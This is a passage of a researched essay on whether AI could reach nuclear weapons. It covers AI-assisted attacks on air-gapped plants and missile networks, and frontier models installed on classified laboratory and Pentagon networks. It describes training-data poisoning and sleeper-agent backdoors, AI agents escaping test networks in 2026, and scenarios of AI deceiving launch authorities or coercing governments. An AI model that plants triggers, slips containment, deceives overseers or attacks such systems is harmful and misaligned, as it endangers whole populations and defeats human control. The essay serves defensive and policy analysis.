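A small model would also be much less capable than Astra. Attackers can freely download only "open-weight" models, whose makers publish the weights, and would have to steal most of the others. In the Frenos tests, the best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%, compared with about 90% for the leading commercial models. But Haigh says open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months, and he expects some to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Both can be correct, because a few months currently make a large difference to a model's score. The first open-weight models to match Astra will probably be too large to run on an office computer. But developers have repeatedly fitted the abilities of older large models into smaller ones,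 so size will become less of an obstacle over time, especially where operators install newer computers.

The slow route would use the drives that people already carry. Malware inside the network could save its results to a USB drive, and a model outside could study them and send back new instructions on the next trip. About half of the air-gap malware that ESET surveyed could receive commands in this way. If an attack needed 200 rounds of trial and correction and the drive made one round trip a week, the attack would take almost four years, with a chance of discovery on every trip. A model that learned more from each round could shorten this considerably by needing fewer rounds, but each round would still take a week.

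Fixed code, written in advance, is the most practical choice. It is small, can run on old machines and, as Stuxnet showed, needs no link to its makers. Another example is fast16, a 2005 program that altered calculation results. According to Help Net Security, parts of it became active only during simulations of explosions and extreme compression, the kind that nuclear weapon designers run. Its makers built their expertise into those activation conditions, so it could work unsupervised on a network they might never see again.

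A frontier model outside the air gap could write code of this kind without running inside it, so neither the model's size nor the age of the target's computers would matter. But the attacker would lose the chance to correct mistakes. When the Booz Allen model edited the wrong display, it checked the result and tried again. The makers of a fixed program would have had to foresee that there were two versions. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time at the first attempt, all ten will work only about 35% of the time.

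A capable model could write many more fallback plans than a human team would have time for and test them on a simulated plant. But it would need to know enough about the real plant to build the simulation, which is another reason leaks like the one at Kudankulam matter.

Less skilled attackers would probably benefit most from AI help, judging by ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. Its USB spreader worked, which gave its makers a possible way to get it across an air gap. But an error in its targeting check made it delete itself, and its functions for controlling industrial equipment were incomplete. A current AI model could probably find the targeting error in minutes and help write some of the missing parts. A state needs this help less, but could use it to prepare attacks on more targets at once.

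### Finding flaws before the equipment enters service

Defenders can use the same skill to look for flaws in their own systems. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox web browser, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found 22 in version 148. This isn't a controlled comparison because the versions differ, but they must share much of their code, and many of the 271 flaws were presumably already in version 148. British government pilot projects have also used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, ITPro reports.

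The best time to do this for an isolated system is before delivery, because somebody has to carry every later fix across the air gap. Haigh advises organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours. A missile force that plans maintenance weeks ahead can't do that, and a reactor operator may have to wait for a shutdown.

Defenders would have to search the same code again after delivery, however, with each important new model and ideally before attackers can use that model. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, a rate of almost sixfold a year, and the models of that spring exceeded this trend. AISI warns that it has few tasks at the longest lengths and that the trend may not continue. Still, the Air Force expects to keep the Sentinel missile until 2075, and a flaw that no model can find in 2030 may be easy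 to find a few years later.

Defenders have a real advantage if they test their own systems with a frontier model. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and the defenders' model finds 90 of them and they fix them. If an attacker's model finds half of all flaws, independently of the first, it will still find about five of the ten that remain. If the attacker uses the same model in the same way, it will mostly find flaws that the defenders have already fixed. The remaining danger comes from an attacker who has a better model, or who knows something about the equipment that the defenders did not give their model.

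A search for programming errors will also miss some of the weaknesses that the Booz Allen models used, such as default passwords and controllers that accept commands from anyone who can reach them. These weaknesses come from decisions about how to design or run the system, and operators have known about many of them for years. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as blaming vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and use on an enormous scale.

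According to Help Net Security, his agency still advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing system that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Much old nuclear equipment is already offline but can't be scanned, patched or monitored either, so every file transferred to it and every device connected to it deserves close scrutiny.

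## AI models installed inside isolated networks

A frontier model is too large to smuggle onto an old control computer, but the network's owner can install one along with the computers needed to run it. Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has 2,560 AI processors, far more than such a model needs. Since 2025, the US nuclear laboratories and the Pentagon have brought frontier models onto classified networks.

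### Why the air gap stops protecting

Once the owner installs a model, the air gap still prevents outsiders from sending it live instructions, and the model can send information out only through the files and people that leave. But the gap does not limit what the model does with the data, users and tools inside the network. Any hidden behaviour it acquired in training comes in with the weights and needs no further contact with whoever put it there. The gap also prevents the developer from monitoring for misuse or withdrawing a faulty version, as it normally could.

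Installation is also an ongoing process, and each new delivery crosses the air gap again. In *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025), Si Hammond, a computing official at NNSA, the US warhead agency, says the agency needs to "train, and consistently retrain" models on its classified data. Staff also bring in reference data and tools, such as programs that let a model search a database or run code. New weights are like any other supplier's update, except that nobody can read them line by line. Even a document brought in for the model to summarise may contain instructions that the model treats as if they came from its user.

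Suppose a site replaces the weights four times a year and updates the tools and the reference data once a month each. That adds 28 crossings a year. If each crossing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying something harmful, the chance of at least one harmful crossing in a year is about 2.8%.

### What the weapons laboratories have installed

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI agreed to install the company's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used the models.

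Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by Joshua Keating, describes how OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, delivered the weights of a model called o3 in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. Guards and locks protect weights from theft or substitution in transit, but they can't help if something was already wrong with the weights when OpenAI packed them.

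Scientists first used the model for general research. Vox reports that Venado moved to the classified network in August 2025, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said on 28 August only that the move had happened "earlier this year". The move cut off several unclassified projects. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia now share the machine and query the model from their desktop computers, so it is on a closed network but not strictly air-gapped. Among other things, they study how plutonium ages and how a damaged or stressed weapon would behave, using data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the last of which took place in 1992. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

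The three laboratories have also built their own prototype, called Chandler. Each laboratory trains the model on its own data, then sends its updated weights to the others. Software averages the three sets and returns the result for another round. The data stays at each laboratory, but sharing the weights creates two risks that an ordinary installation doesn't have. A harmful change at one laboratory could spread, somewhat diluted, to all three, and the weights might carry secrets out, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Sandia Lab News reports that research into preventing such leaks continues.

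Some laboratory chatbots run outside the classified networks. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2025), its staff have used SandiaAI Chat since May 2024 for sensitive but unclassified questions.

### What the Pentagon has installed

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that these prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks, and that one of the contracts reflects OpenAI's deployment there. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

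In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only one of the four companies' chatbots available on classified networks, through outside providers, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct domestic surveillance, and the dispute ended with the company's exclusion from the next round of agreements.

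That round came on 1 May 2026. The Pentagon's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The agreements cover networks that handle secret data, known as Impact Level 6, and more sensitive ones that the Pentagon semi-officially calls Impact Level 7. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, so the list is a better guide to who has permission than to what is running. In July, Senator Warren's office questioned how little Congress and the public know about the military's use of these tools (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

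The press release mentions aims related to planning, such as better awareness and faster decisions, but it doesn't mention any nuclear system. The nearest thing to a nuclear plan is General Anthony Cotton's March 2025 statement for US Strategic Command, which would direct nuclear forces in a war. In the passage that Hays quotes, Cotton says the command will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He is more tentative about the nuclear systems architecture, where he sees "opportunities" to move towards adopting AI. The statement doesn't report that anyone has already put AI into nuclear systems.

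### Which nuclear tasks use AI

"AI in nuclear weapons systems" can describe a chemist's research assistant or a machine that fires missiles. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together more than 60 specialists to discuss such differences. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), includes a paper by Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT and former Pentagon official. Long writes that machine learning already helps to sort the satellite images on which much US targeting, including nuclear targeting, depends. The best public source on network defence is an interview with the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks (2026). They say nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon but mention continuing work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, the nuclear command systems.

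| Task | Publicly known use of AI | No public evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | OpenAI's o3 on Venado, the Chandler prototype | A weapon part whose design rests on a model's unchecked work |
| Planning support | Sorting of satellite images that feed into targeting | A frontier model drafting nuclear war plans |
| Network defence | Work on protecting NC3 | Which networks or models it involves |
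| Launch functions | None | Any AI that checks, issues or carries out a launch order |

Participants in the February meeting said AI was already part of some NC3 components, whereas Shanahan, the retired general, had seen no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put it directly into NC3. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of NC3. The image-sorting software counts as part of NC3 only if the term covers the intelligence that feeds nuclear planning, as well as warning, orders and weapons.

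*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Sandia is developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command settings. This is research, but it is closer to launch decisions than anything on Venado.

The lack of evidence on launch functions mostly concerns the United States. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, it could enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Perimetr followed fixed rules and was not a trained model. Long thinks a leader who distrusts both successors and generals might find an AI version attractive.

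### A model can arrive compromised

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how easily an outsider could plant a hidden trigger in a model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training text. Each altered document linked a rare phrase to random text. The intended effect was harmless, with the model writing gibberish after seeing the phrase and working normally otherwise.

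The trigger was unreliable with 100 altered documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Matching the share that worked on the smallest model would have required more than 5,000 documents for the largest.

Frontier models are much larger than the 13 billion weights tested in the experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough. Writing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour to plant, and making a model write subtly faulty code or overlook a particular intruder may be much harder. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the trigger would have to survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

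The result still matters for isolated networks because a trigger of this kind works without an outside connection. The malware in the SolarWinds update was useless without instructions from the internet, but a phrase in a document that an employee brings in for ordinary reasons could set off a planted trigger. Souly and colleagues also found that during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of altered examples mattered more than their share of the data. A weapons laboratory that fine-tunes a model on its own files therefore has to protect those files from insiders as carefully as it protects the model.

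Varied equipment is a sound principle in nuclear systems, and using several AI suppliers reduces the risk from dishonest employees, since eight companies are unlikely to each have one in the same position. It protects less against poisoned training data, because the companies' models learn from much of the same public text, and one set of poisoned pages could reach several of them.

### Why inspection can't rule out a trigger

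The receiving laboratory can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the weights it received match the file the developer sent. This detects tampering in transit but not poisoning during training, because the fingerprints of a model poisoned before it was sent would still match.

Testing the model's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because a poisoned model passes ordinary tests. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, there are

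(10^5)^3 = 10^15

possibilities. At 1,000 tests a second, checking them all would take over 30,000 years. A trigger could also be longer, or it could be a date or a subject and not a phrase at all.

The remaining option is to examine the weights. This is harder than reading source code, which an engineer can follow line by line, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together and no single number represents the trigger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* compares the problem with treaty inspection. Inspectors could distinguish two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by a treaty, by measuring neutrons. No equivalent measurement exists for a dangerous model, and according to the paper, methods for interpreting a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that experts would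 generally accept as conclusive.

More safety training may also fail to remove a trigger that has not been identified. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour from their largest models, and training on prompts meant to provoke it sometimes made it harder to find. Anthropic researchers later detected these triggers with simple measurements of the models' internal activity. This is encouraging, but they had planted the triggers themselves and knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

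Some back doors may be impossible to detect even in principle. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone who trains certain simple kinds of model can hide a back door that no efficient inspection will find, even with full access to the weights. The strongest version of the proof doesn't cover today's language models, so a reliable scanner for them remains possible. For now, an owner has to assume that the weights might contain a back door and arrange the network so that triggering it would do little harm.

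### The case for installing models

The people who run these networks have good reasons to want help from AI. Malware can stay in an isolated network for months because no outside security company is watching. A model could read the activity records continuously and flag anything suspicious. It could also audit old software whose programmers have retired. Long thinks AI is perhaps most likely to be useful at low risk in maintenance and logistics, partly because much of that work resembles what AI already does for civilian firms and other parts of the military. He suggests it could predict faults, keep software and encryption keys up to date, and help prevent errors like the unnoticed loading of six nuclear missiles at Minot in 2007.

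Auditing is more urgent because attackers will have similar models. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) relays an Associated Press report in which an unnamed official said that Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner's claim is second-hand, and neither account identifies a nuclear system or explains what access the model started with. If Warner's claim is even partly right, leaving those systems unexamined would be riskier than letting a model examine them.

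AI models help the laboratories do better science without nuclear tests. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox that AI might help find an explosive that doesn't react when dropped. Such an explosive would make warheads safer to handle.

Long also sees a role for AI in early warning, where computers already process infrared and radar data with little human help. He thinks it would add only modestly to the existing risk of false alarms. This is his least convincing example, because engineers have learned the present system's faults over decades of use, including some serious false alarms. A new model's faults would be unfamiliar and might first appear in a crisis.

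### The case for keeping them out

Even a model that has not been compromised can be wrong, and people who have come to depend on it may stop checking its output. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting described models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. One panellist argued that the slowness of human channels can be useful because it can give leaders time to calm a nuclear crisis.

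Models can also bring together secrets that were stored separately. Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data on tapes that a robot fetches, away from any accessible network, which limits how much one person can easily take. A model with access to many collections could answer in a minute a question that a spy would have needed months of copying to answer. The damage an insider like Snowden could do would then depend on how well the model enforced each user's permissions.

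The partnerships also make more people and companies worth attacking. CSIS points out that if a thief who wanted only commercial AI secrets broke into a laboratory's computers, the government could mistake the theft for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and respond accordingly. In 2026, AI agents left test networks that their developers thought were closed, so the owner of an isolated network should also expect a model with tools to find any forgotten connection.

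Many of the benefits don't require installing a model on the network it is meant to help. Engineers can copy old launch software to a separate isolated machine and have a model audit it there. For intrusion detection, a data diode could carry activity records from a launch network to a second network where the model runs. The model could raise an alarm but could not send commands back. This protection weakens if people start acting on every alarm without checking it, because a false alarm could lead them to disconnect something important. Decision support is harder to separate in this way because its purpose is to influence the people who decide.

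### Rules and tests

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". According to Hays, it names the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. The wording he quotes is a statement of policy and sets no test that a system must pass. It would permit a model that advises the president, as long as people still carry out the president's decision.

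The act for the following year, which became law in December 2025, directed the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as supply-chain tampering and poisoned data. This addresses compromised models more directly, but it applies to military AI in general, and the Pentagon can't require a scan that nobody knows how to do.

Governments have also promised to keep humans in control. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, traces the promise to a sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. That sentence commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions later that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed a simpler statement, which Pranay Vaddi, one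 of the officials interviewed, would not call an agreement. Russia doesn't appear to have made a comparable pledge.

The American version is stronger than it first looks because the word "informing" extends it to the warnings and summaries that a president sees. But a human in the loop is a weak safeguard if everything that person knows comes through the same model. The operators at Natanz were in the loop, but Stuxnet controlled what their screens showed. Chris McGuire, the other official, disagrees that the pledge keeps AI out of NC3, where he expects AI to be very useful. He reads the pledge as requiring only that the decision to use the weapons stay with the president.

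The most practical proposal so far, from the Federation of American Scientists' March 2026 report, is a testing regime specifically for AI in nuclear-related systems. It would examine each use separately and cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation, cybersecurity, changes in the model's performance over time, and how well people and the model work together. Because many of these systems will be classified or air-gapped, the report says government may need new ways for developers, operators, laboratories and evaluators to collaborate securely. Neither developers nor nuclear staff could design the tests alone, because developers seldom know how nuclear operations work and nuclear staff seldom know how models fail. The report offers its proposals for discussion, without the endorsement of individual participants.

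It also calls for "firebreaks" against function creep, so that a tool approved for one purpose can't take on a more dangerous one without fresh review, testing and authorisation. For example, a model that tracks which missiles are out of order can also show which targets have lost their missile, and a planner might reasonably ask it to suggest a replacement. Long places AI that reassigns weapons during an attack at the risky end of his scale, even with a president's authorisation.

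Tests of this kind would catch many ordinary faults, but a model with a hidden trigger could pass all of them. Testers would also have to repeat them for every new set of weights. If a full test took four months and the developer released a new model every four months, the network would always be at least one model behind. A maintenance team could accept that delay, but a team looking for intruders might face attackers who already have the newer model.

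## Expert judgements on whether AI could reach nuclear weapons

Nobody has published a test of AI against a real nuclear weapons system, so estimates of what it could do there rest on expert judgement. The experts are often considering different harms, which makes their disagreement look sharper than it is. The best-known study examined whether AI could kill every human, which is far harder than causing one unauthorised launch or disabling one squadron of missiles.

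### RAND's test for extinction

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on Cold War nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove this wrong. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate, leaving aside whether it would try.

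The nuclear part of the analysis assumes that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. Even then, Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive. The world's population is too large and too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

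This reasoning assumes that the AI has already got past isolation, so it is not evidence that isolation works. Extinction is also a very demanding standard. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A nuclear war that killed 99% of humanity would therefore not count as extinction.

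*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article in The Sociable that quotes RAND's report at length, lists three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could deliberately put AI into its decision chain. An AI could deceive the people who decide, with political messages or false technical data. Or it could take control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely through computer networks, at some future time when safeguards are weak. The quoted passages present these as alternatives, so keeping AI out of launch decisions would prevent only the first. The article's own summary instead treats them as conditions that an AI would have to meet together.

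The authors found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This finding is only about extinction, so an AI could cause a single launch without contradicting it. They also considered combined attacks, in which nuclear weapons could contribute to extinction even if they could not cause it alone. For example, a less lethal disease might be enough if someone launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

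RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction. The table shows which of them are judged necessary for the lesser harms.

| Needed for extinction, according to RAND | One unauthorised launch | Disabled forces | Stolen information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | No | No | No |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, including a way past the launch codes | Only of equipment that the weapons depend on | No, reading the data is enough |
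| Ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Very probably | Probably, until the damage is done | Probably, until the data is out |
| Ability to keep going without human support | No | No | No |

Two of the four barriers apply only to extinction. Vermeer adds that none of his extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but an accident can disable nuclear forces, as a loose circuit card did in Wyoming in 2010.

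### How good the criticism is

The Existential Risk Observatory published the main criticism a month later, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argues that those who seize power seldom kill everyone, because most people give in much sooner. For example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any means, without needing to hurry. The Observatory therefore thinks RAND should have asked how an AI could gain control.

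This is a good objection in the case of nuclear weapons. An AI that controlled a few warheads, or convincingly claimed to, might be able to coerce a government, and counting the survivors of a global war does not address that danger. The Dutch example is weaker, because Germany had an army ready to occupy the country. An AI inside a launch network would still need people or machines to enforce its demands. It would also have to show that its threat was real, which would alert the people best placed to disconnect it.

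The Observatory also objects that RAND's researchers considered only three methods and tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. That would be a serious problem if they had declared extinction impossible, but Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all. His team considered engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat and thought powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, so the Observatory exaggerates when it says RAND found all three methods highly unlikely to work.

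One reader replied that the post had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction and was not trying to reassure people about nuclear war. This is a fair defence of the study, but it does not justify citing the study as evidence that nuclear weapons are safe.

According to the Observatory, the full report treats deception of people with launch authority and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, and calls them non-existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. If that reading is right, RAND and its critics disagree less about whether AI could gain access to nuclear weapons than their headlines suggest. RAND has also addressed loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which recommends stronger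 protection for model weights, among other measures.

### Are the weapons out of reach?

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an essay for the legal and security website Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether advanced AI could disable a country's nuclear arsenal. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. They are unsure, but give several reasons why arsenals might resist. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and missiles can work with 1950s technology. The United States also divides its weapons among silos, bombers and submarines. "These weapons are not networked," they write, so nobody can hack them directly.

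This description fits warheads, which have no standing network link, but it is too broad for the missiles that carry them, since Minuteman III silos are in constant contact with their launch centres. A machine without an outside connection can also sometimes be reached, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant showed. Goldstein and Salib themselves acknowledge that AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. That is a large exception, because an arsenal that can't receive orders can't be used until a backup takes over.

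Goldstein and Salib also expect governments to react if AI seems about to neutralise their weapons. A government could allow more people to authorise a launch. It could also build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically, perhaps if it stops receiving regular coded messages. They consider such measures extraordinarily dangerous.

A dead hand of this kind would also reverse the usual effect of isolation. Today, when an American launch centre loses contact with its missiles, they do not launch. If the missiles were set to launch unless they received a regular signal, a broken connection could start a war. If that signal were due every 30 minutes, the fault in Wyoming, which lasted nearly 45 minutes, would have been long enough to trigger a launch.

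AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more confident that governments will not hand launch decisions to machines, now or later. Its reasons include that AI has little relevant data to learn from and that an adversary could manipulate its inputs. These are good reasons to distrust a trained model, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a frightened government from building a system with fixed rules, as the Soviet Union did with Perimetr. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that the major nuclear powers formally commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. It also suggests talks on automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled steps towards escalation.

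### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, say nuclear deterrence will probably survive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, they discussed whether AI could make possible a "splendid first strike", which would leave the other side unable to retaliate. The attacker would have to find and destroy the other side's weapons, intercept the surviving ones in flight, or disable its command systems.

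Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. He thinks exploitable flaws may already exist. But nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected anywhere, with several routes for each message and different software on each route. An attacker would probably need to stay inside for a long time, and if the defenders noticed, they might take the intrusion for the start of a war. Because of that risk, the attacker could not test the malware on the real network. It would have to practise on a model, which would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system.

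Even a successful cyber attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy therefore sees cyber attacks mainly as a way to gain time while other forces hunt for submarines and mobile missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that an attack on the command system might delay decisions for minutes or hours, which could still be serious when leaders have only minutes to act.

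The difficulty of testing an attack matters most to a state that needs to be nearly certain of success. China has about 600 warheads, according to the forum essay, so a strike that was 95% successful would leave about 30. 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a written summary of the interview, says most leaders would not take that risk. But Winter-Levy acknowledges a long-running dispute over the value of partial success. Most academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal gains the attacker little, because the rest could still devastate its cities. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On their view, an attack that disabled only part of an arsenal could be worthwhile.

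Other attackers would need less certainty. Stuxnet's makers also had to rehearse on copies, but they could release a new version if the old one fell short, and failure would have meant losing an operation rather than a city. A spy can fail many times as long as nobody notices.

An AI acting for itself might also be less cautious. A reader of the forum essay suggests it could accept losing 99% of its own side, because surviving copies could rebuild. This is speculative, and those copies would still need electricity, chips and repairs, which is why RAND lists survival without human maintainers as one of its four requirements.

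### The people around an isolated system

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is more pessimistic, though mostly about a different problem. For NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 senior specialists and reported the range of their opinions, without claiming a consensus. They asked what an adversary could do with AI and other new technology, and deliberately left aside how AI might come to control nuclear weapons. One specialist told them, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it."

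Much of their concern is about staff. Phones, apps and purchases leave a trail of data that companies sell and hackers steal, and AI can search this data to identify people with nuclear duties. Most staff now carry smartphones. The report contrasts them with one author's father, whom the Air Force posted to a station in Montana in 1969. A foreign spy would have found little to observe about him, because he usually had less than $10 in his wallet and placed at most one catalogue order a year.

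Such data could help an AI outside an air gap find the technician who services a particular machine, or learn which supplier that technician trusts. Shaw and colleagues argue that reliability screening assumes people's weaknesses don't depend on what an adversary does. This criticism is a little harsh, since supervisors keep watching certified staff, though such monitoring does little against deception.

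The evidence that AI can exploit such data is weaker than the warning suggests. Shaw and colleagues write that computer models can use as few as 500 social media actions to predict people's behaviour better than their spouses can. They cite a 2015 study by Wu Youyou and colleagues, but that study was about judging personality. Knowing that a technician is anxious or sociable is useful to a recruiter, but getting that technician to plug in a drive would take much more.

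### Sorting the disagreement by harm

Once each claim is matched to a harm, fewer of them conflict.

| Claim | Main harm | How far it depends on isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Launching every warhead would not cause extinction (RAND) | The results of unauthorised use on the largest scale | Not at all, because it assumes isolation has failed |
| Nobody can hack the weapons directly (Goldstein and Salib) | Unauthorised use | Heavily |
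| An attacker could not be sure of disabling a whole arsenal (Winter-Levy and Lalwani) | Disabled forces | Partly, though backups and secrecy also matter |
| Adversaries can find and manipulate nuclear staff (Shaw and colleagues) | All three harms | Closely, because staff carry things across the gap |

The experts give more reasons to doubt unauthorised use than any other scenario, including isolation, codes and the people who check orders. None of them describes a complete route from an outside computer to a launched missile. But RAND's finding of no plausible way to cause extinction doesn't rule out such a route, and Goldstein and Salib are confident only about the weapons themselves. It is fair to conclude that an AI would find unauthorised use very hard, and that nobody outside government can quantify the difficulty.

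The main disagreement is over whether AI could disable nuclear forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a strong case that an attacker could not count on disabling a large arsenal completely, but their case doesn't rule out disabling one squadron or one communications link for an hour. Such an attack might be of little use to a state planning a war, but it could cause panic in a crisis.

Information theft gets the least attention, although it is probably the first harm that AI will make easier. A thief can collect much of the information from contractors without entering an isolated network. The stolen information also makes testing easier for a saboteur, because it helps them build a better replica.

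Even a perfect air gap would not stop false warnings, faked messages to leaders, what Shanahan calls false confidence in AI-shaped information, or the cheap mass-produced weapons that the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) predicts by the mid-2030s, because none of these requires breaching an isolated system.

### "No system is perfect"

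People who expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to reach nuclear weapons often argue that every system has flaws and that such an AI would find one. The first claim is sound. The networks at Davis-Besse, in South Korea and in AISI's tests all had connections that the people in charge did not know about. One of NTI's interviewees said that China and Russia have shown they can create new weaknesses in an adversary's networks as well as exploit existing ones, so capable attackers don't have to find a flaw that is already there.

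But a flaw is useful only if the attacker can exploit it before the defenders notice. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance d of alerting the defenders, who then end the campaign. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. The overall chance of success, P, must satisfy

P = s + (1 − s − d)P, which gives P = s ÷ (s + d).

If, to use invented figures, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds and 1 in 50 alerts the defenders, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding before alerting them, however patient it is. An AI that made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed would raise the chance to about 33%. If it also became ten times less likely to alert anyone, the chance would be about 83%. So an AI wouldn't have to be all-powerful to have a good chance, but it would have to be much better at both breaking in and hiding.

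The formula understates an attacker's chances in one respect, because an AI that failed against one supplier could try another, whose defenders might never hear about the first attempt. But it also overstates them by treating success as a single event. An attacker would have to get past several barriers of different kinds, and a flaw that reveals a maintenance schedule doesn't also provide a valid launch code. Defenders will have AI too, and Winter-Levy regards it as an open question which side will gain more.

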